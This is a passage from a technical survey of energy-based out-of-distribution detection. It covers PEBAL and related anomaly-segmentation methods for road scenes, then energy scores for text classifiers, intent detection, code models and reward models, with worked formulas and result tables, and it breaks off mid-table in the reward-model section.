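Tian and colleagues describe the $\beta_2$ term as a sparsity constraint, meant to keep anomalous pixels rare. As printed, it does the opposite. Familiar pixels should have energies of −12 or lower, so shrinking $|E_\omega|$ moves them towards zero, the anomalous end of the scale. This penalty would suit a score on which zero means normal. The mistake probably does little harm, because when a familiar pixel's energy is one unit above its margin, the margin loss pushes it down thousands of times harder than the penalty pushes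 it up.

### The abstention class

The network's last layer grows from 19 outputs to 20, and the twentieth stands for abstention. How much the network gains by abstaining depends on a penalty that PEBAL calculates separately for each pixel:

$$a_\omega=(-E_\omega)^2$$

The penalty for abstaining is 144 at the margin for familiar pixels, four times the penalty of 36 at the margin for outliers. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty for all inputs, which Tian and colleagues consider too crude for scenes that mix large nearby objects with tiny distant ones.

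The paper prints the abstention loss for a pixel with correct class $y$ as

$$-\log\Big(f_{y,\omega}+\frac{f_{Y+1,\omega}}{a_\omega}\Big)$$

where $Y$ is the number of known classes and $f$ stands for logits. This cannot be right as it stands, because logits can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. With a logit of −3 for the correct class and 0 for abstention, the loss would be undefined.

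The source of the loss suggests what it should contain. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) turns classification with $m$ classes into a problem with $m+1$ classes and compares prediction to betting on a horse race. In slides on the method, Ziyin (2019) writes the objective as the average of $\log(o\,b_y+b_0)$, where $b_y$ is the bet on the correct class, $b_0$ the sum held in reserve and $o$ the payout. The bets and the reserve are shares of the gambler's money, so they correspond to softmax probabilities. Factoring out the payout gives

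$$\log(o\,b_y+b_0)=\log o+\log\Big(b_y+\frac{b_0}{o}\Big)$$

The last term has the same form as PEBAL's loss, with probabilities in place of logits and the penalty $a_\omega$ in place of the payout.

A training log supports this reading. The blogger StarTwinkle ran the released code in 2022 and reported, in *【论文+代码】PEBAL*, an average abstention loss of 0.465 in the first epoch and 0.257 in the last. Probabilities give small positive values like these, whereas the printed formula would give roughly −2.3 with a correct-class logit of about 10.

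With a fixed payout $o$, the term $\log o$ is constant and doesn't affect training. PEBAL replaces $o$ with the penalty $a_\omega$, which changes as the network learns, and its loss has no $\log a_\omega$ term. If training adjusts the energy through the penalty, as Tian and colleagues' description of joint optimisation implies, the network can reduce the loss by making $a_\omega$ smaller, which raises the energy. This also applies to familiar pixels that have some abstention probability, but the margin loss counteracts it there.

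### How much abstaining the loss produces

Tian and colleagues mark all 20 labels as correct for a pasted pixel. The most direct reading is that the loss is summed over those labels. With the penalty held at 36, this sum is lowest when the abstention class gets only about 11% of the probability and the known classes share the rest equally. Abstaining completely minimizes the sum only when the penalty is 20 or less, which requires an energy above about −4.5.

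At the outlier margin of −6, the loss mostly spreads probability evenly over the known classes, much like outlier exposure with a uniform target. This may be why PEBAL works without using the abstention probability as its score. PEBAL computes both the smoothed energy map and the ordinary segmentation from the 19 known classes alone.

Squaring the energy discards its sign, so a pixel with an energy of +12 gets the same penalty as a familiar one at −12. Large positive energies are probably rare, since the margin loss stops raising an outlier's energy once it reaches −6.

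PEBAL fine-tunes only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters. Training lasts 20 epochs of about 12 minutes each on one GPU. Meta-OoD retrains 137.1 million parameters and takes about 26 minutes per epoch. PEBAL processes an image in 0.55 seconds, while Meta-OoD takes 0.85 seconds and SynBoost, which compares the image with a reconstruction, takes 1.95 seconds.

### What each part contributes

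Tian and colleagues trained several versions of a segmentation model on the same pasted objects and tested them on LostAndFound. The baseline has an extra OOD class and is trained to maximise entropy on the outliers, which spreads the probabilities evenly.

| Training | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy baseline | 96.88% | 69.02% | 8.03% |
| Energy loss | 97.88% | 70.24% | 8.92% |
| Abstention loss, fixed penalty | 98.67% | 72.73% | 3.81% |
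| Energy and abstention losses | 99.63% | 77.19% | 1.19% |
| Both, with regularisation | 99.76% | 78.29% | 0.81% |

Energy without outlier training had an AP of 66.37% and an FPR95 of 15.69% on this test. Training with the energy loss alone nearly halves FPR95 but adds less than four points of AP, and it is hardly better than the entropy baseline. Combining the energy loss with abstention improves every metric.

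This comparison does not isolate the effect of the squared-energy penalty, the most distinctive part of PEBAL. The combined version adds the energy loss and replaces the fixed penalty with the adaptive one, so either change could account for the extra 4.5 points of AP over abstention alone. Separating them would require a version with both losses and a fixed penalty.

The 1.1-point gain in AP from regularisation is also uncertain, because changing the weight of the energy loss alters AP by about as much. In the supplementary tests, AP was 78.29% with a weight of 0.01 and 77.15% with 0.1, although the main text says that the experiments used 0.1. The margins mattered little, with AP staying between 76.9% and 78.3% for familiar margins from −12 to −22 and outlier margins from −2 to −8.

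### Results on other test sets

Each cell in the next table gives AP and FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positives. The Fishyscapes results are for the public validation images.

| Test set | Network | Plain energy | PEBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | WideResNet-38 | 66.37% / 15.69% | 78.29% / 0.81% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | WideResNet-38 | 16.05% / 41.78% | 58.81% / 4.76% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | ResNet-101 | 25.79% / 32.26% | 59.83% / 6.49% |
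| Fishyscapes Static | WideResNet-38 | 41.68% / 17.78% | 92.08% / 1.52% |
| Fishyscapes Static | ResNet-101 | 31.66% / 37.32% | 82.73% / 6.81% |
| Road Anomaly | WideResNet-38 | 19.54% / 70.17% | 45.10% / 44.58% |
| Road Anomaly | ResNet-101 | 24.44% / 63.36% | 62.37% / 28.29% |

PEBAL improves on plain energy in every row, by 12 to 51 AP points. However, SynBoost had a higher AP than PEBAL (60.58%) on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images with the WideResNet-38. The Mahalanobis score reached 56.57% there without any outlier training, but only 27.37% on Static and 14.37% on Road Anomaly.

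On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, PEBAL's AP was 44.17%, almost 15 points lower than on the validation images. Tian and colleagues used the validation results to choose which checkpoint to keep, so those results are somewhat optimistic. The hidden images may also be harder. SynBoost's AP fell by even more, to 43.22%, which leaves PEBAL less than a point ahead. PEBAL had a clearer advantage in FPR95, with 7.58% against SynBoost's 15.79%.

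Even a false-positive rate of 7.58% produces many false alarms when anomalies are so rare. About 0.3% of scored pixels are anomalous, so a threshold that catches 95% of them flags roughly 26 familiar pixels for every anomalous one. On Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are more common and look like the training outliers, the hidden-test result was almost the same as the validation result, with an AP of 92.38%.

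Results can vary greatly between training runs. The released network reproduced the published validation AP of 58.8%, but a network that the blogger StarTwinkle trained with the same code ended at 42.1%. Its FPR95 was 16.7%, more than three times the published value. StarTwinkle used half the published batch size and twice as many epochs, and the results went up and down during training. One blogger's run is weak evidence against the method, but users will probably need validation anomalies to choose a good stopping point.

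Road Anomaly remained the hardest test, and the choice of network matters most there. ResNet-101 scores 17 points of AP higher than WideResNet-38. A second WideResNet-38 with the standard Cityscapes split did no better (44.41%), so the unusual split used for the first does not explain the gap. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that PEBAL is less effective on this dataset and attribute this to its more varied and realistic anomalies.

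### The cost to ordinary segmentation

Fine-tuning lowered the mean overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU) on Cityscapes by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. StarTwinkle measured 89.57% with the released WideResNet-38, compared with 90.3% before fine-tuning. The WideResNet-38 had probably trained on many of those validation images, so the ResNet-101 is a fairer test of how much fine-tuning lowers mIoU. Its mIoU also fell by no more than 0.7 points.

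These figures don't include the correct labels lost when the detector wrongly flags familiar pixels. Jung and colleagues did measure this effect for their own method.

### Training with fewer kinds of outlier

No training set can cover everything that might appear on a road, so it matters how many kinds of outlier PEBAL needs to train on. Tian and colleagues trained it with outliers from random subsets of the 80 COCO classes and averaged the results over six random seeds.

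On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP was 53.57% with a single class and 57.86% with 75% of the classes. On Static, it was 85.84% and 91.85%. The standard deviation between seeds on Lost & Found was about three to four points, so much of the difference there could be due to chance. A single class brings most of the improvement over plain energy, even though some of the classes, such as dining tables and clocks, are unlikely to appear on a road.

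Reducing the number of training examples while keeping all 80 classes had a similarly small effect. With 5% of the examples, AP was 54.32% on Lost & Found and 89.11% on Static.

One explanation is that fine-tuning mainly teaches the network to give familiar pixels consistently low energy, and almost any outlier provides enough contrast for this. Another is that the network learns what pasted objects have in common, but this would not easily explain the gains on real obstacles. Pasting familiar objects, such as Cityscapes cars, into new positions would help distinguish the two, because a detector that relies on signs of pasting would flag those cars as well.

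### Leaving the segmentation network unchanged

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, argue that retraining a segmentation network shifts the boundaries between familiar classes. Pixels from less common classes, such as fences and pavements, may then be labelled as road. Their method, RPL, freezes the whole network and adds a separate module that learns to detect anomalies.

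The module uses the network's intermediate features to calculate a correction to them. The frozen final layers then run once on the original features, which leaves the segmentation unchanged, and once on the corrected features, which gives a second set of logits. The detector calculates energy from this second set.

On familiar pixels, training makes the second prediction agree with the first, in both the chosen class and the overall uncertainty. On pasted pixels it applies what the paper calls a positive energy loss:

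$$\ell_{\text{out}}=\sum_{\omega\in\text{outliers}}\max(0,-E_\omega)$$

A pasted pixel with an energy of −6 would satisfy PEBAL's margin, but this loss gives it a penalty of 6, and training continues to raise its energy until it reaches zero, where all 19 logits are negative. The loss excludes familiar pixels, so they cannot outweigh the outliers as the road did in the laptop example.

Liu, Ding and colleagues consider the absence of margins an advantage because margins are hard to tune. In effect, the loss has a margin fixed at zero, and someone still has to choose its weight, which is 0.05 here.

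The more serious gap is that neither loss directly keeps the energy of familiar pixels low. The agreement on familiar pixels covers only softmax probabilities, which stay the same when every logit falls by the same amount. In principle, the module could satisfy both losses by lowering all logits equally at every pixel, without distinguishing unknown pixels from familiar ones.

A third loss trains the module to separate familiar pixels from anomalous ones. It pulls together the internal vectors of pixels of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds. Its examples include complete COCO images as well as pasted street scenes. The COCO backgrounds count as familiar, so the module learns not to treat unusual surroundings as anomalies in themselves.

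This addresses a weakness that Liu, Ding and colleagues illustrate with examples of country roads, where PEBAL marks many ordinary pixels as anomalous and misses one of the real anomalies. They report that RPL improves on the previous best results by around ten points of FPR95 and seven points of AP across Fishyscapes, the SegmentMeIfYouCan sets and Road Anomaly, and that the module also works with Meta-OoD and PEBAL.

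### Outliers that resemble common classes

PEBAL and RPL treat all pasted pixels alike, but a trained network mistakes them for some classes more often than others. It might label 60% of them as building and only 2% as train. Balanced energy regularisation, a 2023 method, adjusts the energy loss for this imbalance by penalising outliers more heavily when they resemble a class that the network often assigns to outliers.

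A simple weight with this property is

$$Z_\omega=\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_{c,\omega}\,q_c$$

where $p_{c,\omega}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ at the pixel and $q_c$ is the share of all outlier pixels that the network assigns to that class. An outlier that the network confidently labels as building then has a weight of 0.6, and one that it labels as train has a weight of 0.02.

This weighting reverses the usual remedy for imbalance, which gives more weight to rare cases. The reason is that the detector would often miss unknown objects that resemble a class with many outliers. Real trains are also rare in street scenes, and strongly pushing train-like outliers toward high energy could easily raise the energy of real trains too. The drawback is weaker training against unknown objects that look like trains.

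### Combining energy with a dataset classifier

Energy remains low for an unknown object that the network confidently mistakes for a known one. *DenseHybrid* (2022) adds a second source of evidence, a small classifier that estimates for each pixel whether it comes from the training scenes or from the auxiliary outliers. The anomaly score is the ratio of the outlier probability to an unnormalised density, and the density is the familiar sum of exponentials of the logits. In logarithms this becomes

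$$s_\omega=\log P(\text{outlier}\mid x)_\omega+E_\omega$$

Suppose a pixel on a real person and a pixel on a tiger that the network labels as a person both have an energy of −10, so energy alone would rank them equally. If the dataset classifier gives the person pixel a 1% probability of being an outlier and the tiger pixel 60%, their scores are −14.6 and −10.5, so the tiger pixel scores higher.

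Energy can help in the same way when the classifier fails. An object unlike any of the auxiliary outliers might get a probability of only 2%, but with an energy of −5 its score is −8.9, well above the person's. The combination fails when both signals are wrong about the same object. The effect of weighting the two terms equally also depends on how widely the network's energies vary, which can differ between networks.

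*DenseHybrid* reports an AP of 30.2%, an FPR95 of 13.0% and an AUROC of 95.6% on StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes. It also measures how false alarms affect segmentation, which PEBAL's segmentation figures leave out. It chooses a threshold in one simulated town, applies it in another, and treats both missed anomalies and wrongly flagged familiar pixels as segmentation errors.

By this measure, mean overlap fell from 63.0% without unknown objects to 45.8% with them. The method clearly beat the max logit, but the researchers conclude that even the best anomaly detectors cannot yet make segmentation work as well with unknown objects as without them.

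### Scores for mask-based networks

The methods above all classify each pixel separately. Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former propose a set of regions and classify each region as a whole. For each proposal $q$, the network predicts a mask value $m_{q,\omega}$ between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability $p_q(c)$ for each class. It can also label a proposal as "no object". The usual score for a class at a pixel combines them:

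$$L_{c,\omega}=\sum_q p_q(c)\,m_{q,\omega}$$

If one proposal covers a pixel with a mask value of 0.98 and has a 97% probability of being road, the pixel's road score is about 0.95. Unlike ordinary logits, these scores are never negative and rarely go far above 1.

The log-sum-exp is a poor fit for such values. A class with a score of zero contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum, so 18 absent classes contribute 18, while a class with a score of 0.95 contributes only 2.6. A clearly recognised road pixel therefore has an energy of −3.02, and a pixel with zero for every class has an energy of −2.94. This small gap does not matter if the ranking is right, but the ranking can be wrong at the border between two regions.

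Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, define an outlier as something that all the known classes reject, which gives the method its name, Rejected by All. Their score adds up the classes' scores after a function $\sigma$ has limited each one to a fixed range, and reverses the sign:

$$\text{RbA}_\omega=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sigma(L_{c,\omega})$$

Higher energy means a more novel pixel. Suppose a pixel between road and pavement scores 0.5 for each, a pixel of an unknown crate scores 0.9 for road, and all other scores are zero. Their energies are −3.01 and −3.02, so energy ranks the border as slightly more novel than the crate. Adding the scores instead gives 1.0 for the border and 0.9 for the crate, so the crate, with the lower total, ranks as more novel. This order is better because the known classes together fully account for the border pixel.

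The sum also has a basis in probability. A pixel has only one true class, so the known classes exclude each other, and the probability that none of them applies is one minus the sum of their probabilities. RbA follows this rule only approximately, because mask scores are not exact probabilities and the limiting function changes them further.

Predicting regions also helps reduce noise. Nayal and colleagues say that pixel-by-pixel detectors produce uneven maps that do not follow the shapes of objects. A mask gives all the pixels in a region the same class probabilities, which should reduce isolated false alarms. In their experiments, existing anomaly scores also worked better with mask-based networks, and RbA did best. Fine-tuning with a few outliers improved detection further without harming ordinary segmentation.

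A mask can also spread an error across a whole region. If the network proposes a region around a tiger and confidently classifies it as a person, every pixel in the region gets a high score for a known class, and the sum is as high as it would be for a real person. Conversely, a familiar object that no proposal covers looks unknown.

Researchers have continued to use energy since mask-based networks appeared. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* used it in 2025, and Zhang, Huang and Cao used it in 2026.

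## Energy scores for text classifiers and reward models

The single-label energy formula carries over to text classifiers without change. An encoder, usually a pre-trained transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, turns a sentence $u$ into a feature vector $h(u)$. A final layer then computes one logit for each of $K$ topics or intents (an intent is what the user wants, such as checking a balance). The energy is

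$$E(u)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{w_k\cdot h(u)+b_k}$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias for intent $k$. The sum runs over intents, so a sentence gets one score however many words it has.

Suppose a banking assistant classifies messages into three intents: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card. "How much is in my account?" gets the logits (7, 1, 0) and an energy of −7.0. "Book me a table for two" gets (1.5, 1, 0.5) and an energy of −2.2, so a threshold of −4 accepts the first message and rejects the second. But "Transfer my prescription to another pharmacy" might get (0, 6, 1) because of its first word. Its energy is −6.0, so the assistant would accept it as a request to transfer money.

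### New meanings and new styles

The pharmacy request is unfamiliar because the assistant does not support its meaning. Text can also be unfamiliar because of its style or source. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call the first case a semantic shift and the second a background shift. For example, a background shift occurs when a classifier trained to separate positive from negative film reviews is applied to book reviews. Words such as "best" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie".

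They treat a text $x$ as two independent parts, semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$, and assume that the background carries no information about the label $y$. It then cancels out of the class probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

An ideal classifier's MSP therefore does not change when only the style changes. The likelihood of the text, $p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, depends on both meaning and background. A language model can use it to detect a new style, but ordinary variation in background may make a new meaning hard to detect.

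The argument does not determine the energy. Suppose the logits are $f_y(x)=\log p(\phi_s,y)+c(x)$. Every choice of $c(x)$ gives the same class probabilities, but the energy is $-\log p(\phi_s)-c(x)$. It measures the likelihood of the whole text if $c(x)=\log p(\phi_b)$, and does not depend on the background if $c(x)=0$. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases, so only experiments can show how energy responds to style.

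Arora and colleagues compared the MSP of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the average log probability per token from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same training text. The table gives AUROC for some of their 14 pairs of datasets. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second.

| Shift | Training data | Unfamiliar data | Text likelihood | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
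| Semantic | Five news topics | Other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Semantic | Four Wikipedia categories | Other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Background | SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Background | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Background | SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% |

MSP performed best on both semantic shifts, and text likelihood performed best on 11 of the 12 background shifts. But a low MSP result on a background shift is not necessarily a fault. The SST-2 classifier was 94.4% accurate on Yelp and 93.8% accurate on its own test data, so there was little reason to reject the Yelp reviews. A detector would have been useful for the shift from SNLI to MNLI, because accuracy fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 77.9% on MNLI.

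Text likelihood is a poor novelty score for repetitive text, because repetition is easy for language models to predict. On a test set made by adding "and true is true" five times to ordinary MNLI examples, likelihood had an AUROC of 19.6%, so the altered text usually scored as more familiar than the original. MSP was near chance on the same examples, at 51.6%.

### Energy and MSP on fine-tuned encoders

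*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) tests energy scores with RoBERTa-large on four datasets, using texts from other tasks, such as translation, as the OOD data. *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation* (Ouyang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) uses BERT on two sets of requests to digital assistants, with unsupported requests as the OOD data. The table gives each paper's AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

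| Training data | Classes | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 88.9% | 87.7% | 96.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 94.7% | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS (assistant requests) | 5 | 95.1% | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| TREC-10 (questions) | 6 | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 20 | 94.6% | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 150 | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

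Energy and MSP are nearly tied on Zhou and colleagues' four datasets, averaging 94.0% and 94.1%. Across six datasets, energy is slightly worse on the four with few classes and better on the two with many. This is weak evidence for a rule, because there are only six datasets and they also differ in other ways, but there are reasons to expect this pattern.

With two classes, a gradient step on cross-entropy raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers the other. If both start near zero, they stay close to opposites, $f$ and $-f$. MSP is then $1/(1+e^{-2|f|})$ and energy is $-\log(e^{f}+e^{-f})$. Both depend only on the size of $f$, so they rank sentences in the same order. Real networks only approximate this symmetry because they compute both logits from shared features. On IMDB, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, energy accepted 49.5% of OOD texts and MSP 40.6%.

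When many classes are similar, a familiar text can get a low MSP without its energy rising, as can also happen with images. On 20 Newsgroups, using energy reduced the share of accepted OOD texts from 30.5% to 15.8%. Neither team tested the max logit, which differs from negated energy by at most 0.7 with two classes and at most 5.0 with 150.

The Mahalanobis score is ahead on all six datasets. Energy depends on the features only through the $K$ logits, so a two-class classifier reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to two. If the class weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the feature vectors (5, 0) and (5, 9) both get logits of 5 and −5, and therefore the same energy. A distance score can distinguish them if the training texts all lie near (5, 0) and (−5, 0).

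Zhou and colleagues also trained the encoder with a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For two texts of different classes with features $h_i$ and $h_n$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\;\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the training batch. If the margin is 4 and two texts of different classes are at a squared distance of 1, the penalty is 3.

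With this training, the Mahalanobis score accepted 1.7% of OOD texts, down from 7.3%. The energy score still accepted 31.0%, down from 34.7%, and its AUROC barely changed (94.0% to 93.9%). Energy probably improved so little because the loss arranges the features but does not constrain the level of the logits. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset.

These distance scores are near-perfect because the test is easy. Arora and colleagues left out texts from other tasks because users usually know what a system is for. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one class of the same dataset, no score they tested reached an AUROC of 80%. On 20 Newsgroups, MSP reached 76.4% and the Mahalanobis score reached 77.2%, or 78.5% with contrastive training. They did not test energy in this experiment.

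### How fine-tuning affects the scores

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured the scores after each epoch (one pass through the training data), using the smaller RoBERTa-base. The table gives classification accuracy and then AUROC for two cases. In the first, RTE texts are OOD for a 20 Newsgroups classifier. In the second, SST-2 reviews are OOD for an IMDB classifier, a background shift because the labels are the same. Energy and MSP need a trained final layer, so they have no values at epoch 0.

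| Training data → OOD data | Epoch | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0 | 5.3% | – | – | 100.0% |
| | 1 | 79.1% | 75.7% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| | 10 | 85.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 94.5% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0 | 50.0% | – | – | 99.6% |
| | 1 | 93.8% | 69.9% | 67.5% | 95.1% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 78.1% | 79.4% | 89.3% |

On 20 Newsgroups, energy's lead over MSP in AUROC shrinks from nine points to two as training continues. Its advantage lasts longer at a strict threshold, where after ten epochs energy accepts 46.9% of the RTE texts and MSP accepts 68.4%. On the two-class IMDB data, the scores stay within about two and a half points of each other, and after ten epochs both accept 81.3% of the SST-2 reviews. Energy was hardly better than MSP at detecting this change of style, although in principle it could have picked it up.

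The Mahalanobis score works best before any fine-tuning, because the pre-trained encoder already clusters texts by source. Fine-tuning splits the familiar cluster by class, and unfamiliar texts then land between the classes. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between detection and accuracy.

Without fine-tuning, the encoder does poorly when the new classes come from the same source as the training classes. With some HuffPost news categories as ID and others as OOD, its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 55.0%, which rose to 87.7% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The distance to the nearest training example did better, at 81.6% before fine-tuning and 92.5% after. The main results table gives identical figures for cross-entropy and contrastive training in this test, which looks like a copying error, but a second set of measurements gives similar values.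 An assistant that has to recognise unsupported requests from its usual customers faces the same problem, so it needs a fine-tuned encoder.

### Larger generative models

BERT and RoBERTa read the whole sentence at once. GPT-style models read from left to right to predict the next token, and a classifier built on one usually takes its features from the last token. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested six GPT-style models with training methods that update only a small set of parameters. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's frozen weights, and adapters insert small trainable modules between its layers.

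The table gives AUROC for three of the six models. CLINC150 includes a set of unsupported requests. Banking77 has 77 closely related banking intents, some of which were treated as unknown.

| Model | CLINC150: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Banking77: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 93.22% | 95.79% | 77.63% | 90.12% | 91.32% | 75.32% |
| GPT-2 large | 96.21% | 97.77% | 96.93% | 93.02% | 93.45% | 92.44% |
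| GPT-J | 97.34% | 98.50% | 97.91% | 94.11% | 95.10% | 93.66% |

Energy outperforms both other scores with all six models on both datasets, whereas on encoders it usually does worse than the Mahalanobis score. Cho and colleagues suggest that the last token's features suit next-token prediction and summarise the sentence poorly. That explanation fits the results for the small models, but the gap nearly closes with the larger ones.

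Energy outperforms MSP only slightly, by 1.2 to 2.6 points on CLINC150 and 0.4 to 1.2 on Banking77. The choice of model matters more, since moving from GPT-2 small to GPT-J raises energy's AUROC by 2.7 and 3.8 points respectively. The comparison is labelled "LoRA", but seven of its twelve energy values match Cho and colleagues' results for adapters, not LoRA, so it is unclear which method produced them. GPT-J has about six billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

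When Cho and colleagues used the pre-trained features directly, larger models improved more on the distant CLINC150 requests than on the related banking intents. The researchers suspect that classifiers rely on particular words, as in the pharmacy example, and suggest generating OOD requests that contain such words.

### Training on altered requests

Ouyang and colleagues had already generated training outliers by changing the words that reveal a request's intent. Their method, GOT, finds these words by comparing how likely each word is under a language model conditioned on the intent with how likely it is under a general one. In "How much did I spend this week", for example, it picks "spend".

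It then looks for replacements that suit the sentence but would be unusual in any supported request. The score for a candidate word $c$ is

$$Q(c)=\log p(c\mid\text{context})-\log\sum_{y}p(c\mid\text{preceding words},y)\,p(y)$$

If "drink" has a probability of 1% in this context but only 0.01% across the known intents, it scores 4.6, the natural log of the ratio. A word with a probability of 2% under both models scores zero. The resulting sentence, "How much did I drink this week", resembles a banking request but means something different.

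Some replacements leave the meaning almost unchanged, so GOT also weights each altered request. It estimates how removing the request from training would change the classifier's loss on validation data, and gives a low weight to requests whose removal would reduce the loss. A question about insurance got a weight of only 0.19 after "benefits" was replaced with "services". But the validation data contain only known intents, so the weight measures harm to classification, not whether the altered request is really OOD. For example, changing "what's on the reminder list" to "what's on the agenda list" produced a request with a weight of 0.78, the highest among the published examples, although the two requests are very similar.

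Finally, the classifier trains on the weighted requests with the energy margin loss, using margins of −8 for real requests and −5 for altered ones. Each cell in the table below gives AUROC and FPR95.

| Detector | CLINC150 | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.5% / 16.4% | 95.1% / 37.0% |
| Energy | 96.7% / 14.3% | 94.4% / 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9% / 11.8% | 97.9% / 8.8% |
| Energy, trained on altered requests without weights | 97.2% / 12.3% | 97.9% / 8.3% |
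| Energy, trained on weighted altered requests | 97.3% / 11.4% | 98.9% / 3.9% |
| MSP, trained on weighted altered requests | 97.2% / 11.8% | not reported |
| Energy, trained on Wikipedia sentences | 96.1% / 17.0% | not reported |

Training on altered requests helps most on SNIPS, where plain energy was the weakest score in the table. On CLINC150, when training pushes the classifier's probabilities for these requests towards uniform, MSP improves more than energy does and performs almost as well. Training on altered requests therefore seems to matter more than the choice of score.

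Training with nearly 15,000 Wikipedia sentences as outliers made the energy score perform slightly worse than it did with no outlier training. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the sentences having little in common with the requests. Broad collections of photographs worked well as outliers for image classifiers, but here the useful outliers were close to the familiar data.

Ouyang and colleagues found that detection on CLINC150 was best when the margin loss had a weight of 0.1 and got worse at higher weights. They describe this as a trade-off with cross-entropy. They do not report how the margin loss affected the accuracy of intent classification.

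### Training on source code

In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui and Yu trained networks to sort C programs into 104 classes by what the programs do, and to predict the names of Java methods. Adding the margin loss raised classification accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points across four networks. For method names, the change in F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) ranged from −1.3 to +1.3 points across five networks. The loss therefore did little harm to ordinary performance on either task.

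For TBCNN, a network that reads a program's syntax tree, AUROC on C programs was 14.74% with MSP, 74.05% with plain energy and 99.95% after training with margins. The MSP figure is below 50% because the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar programs than about familiar ones.

The near-perfect result is less impressive because the training and test outliers were random parts of one collection, Project CodeNet. The network could have used formatting or style to tell CodeNet programs from those it was trained to classify. Bui and Yu selected the outliers by programming language only, so some may also perform one of the 104 known functions. Testing on outliers from an independent source would show how far the improvement extends.

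The printed margins, −3 to −7 for familiar programs and −15 to −27 for outliers, also appear to be swapped. With margins of −5 and −19, an energy of −10 for every program would incur no penalty, so the loss would not separate the two groups.

Bui and Yu also tested the detector as a filter for the method-naming task. They set an energy threshold of −15.82 and left out every Java method above it, which removed 64% of the ordinary test data. F1 on the remaining methods was 74.38%, compared with 44.34% when 64% was removed at random. Energy evidently identified methods that the network named badly. But those methods came from the nominally in-distribution test set, so a high score may partly reflect an input's difficulty, not just its novelty.

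### Reward models

A reward model gives a number to a language model's response to a prompt, with higher values for responses that people should prefer. Developers use it to train language models and to judge their answers. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a label marks the better one. If the two rewards are $r_0$ and $r_1$, the predicted probability that the first response is better is

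$$P(\text{first is better})=\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, treat the two responses as two classes and define the energy of the prompt with its responses as

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\big)$$

They chose energy because it needs only the rewards, whereas most alternatives need access to the model's internal features or its training data.

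As with any softmax, adding a constant $c$ to both rewards leaves the preference unchanged but shifts the energy:

$$-\log\big(e^{r_0+c}+e^{r_1+c}\big)=S-c$$

The reward pairs (2, 0) and (−1, −3) both imply an 88% chance that the first response is better. Their energies are −2.13 and 0.87, so a threshold of zero accepts the first pair and rejects the second.

The constant can also differ from one prompt to another. Preference training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it does not determine how high the rewards for a question about cooking are relative to those for one about tax. The detector depends on this difference because it compares energies across prompts.

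A reward should also vary with quality, so poor text can look novel, a problem that topic classifiers do not have. This happens because $S$ is always within 0.7 of the negative of the higher reward. Two good summaries of an ordinary post, with rewards of 3 each, have an energy of −3.7. Two poor summaries of the same post, with rewards of −3 each, have an energy of 2.3 and look novel, although the post and the language are familiar.

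LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on an existing reward model and a dataset of English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows how often the model ranked the right summary higher and how well the energy score detected the translated text, averaged over the three languages.

| Translated part | Reward model accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
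|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | – |
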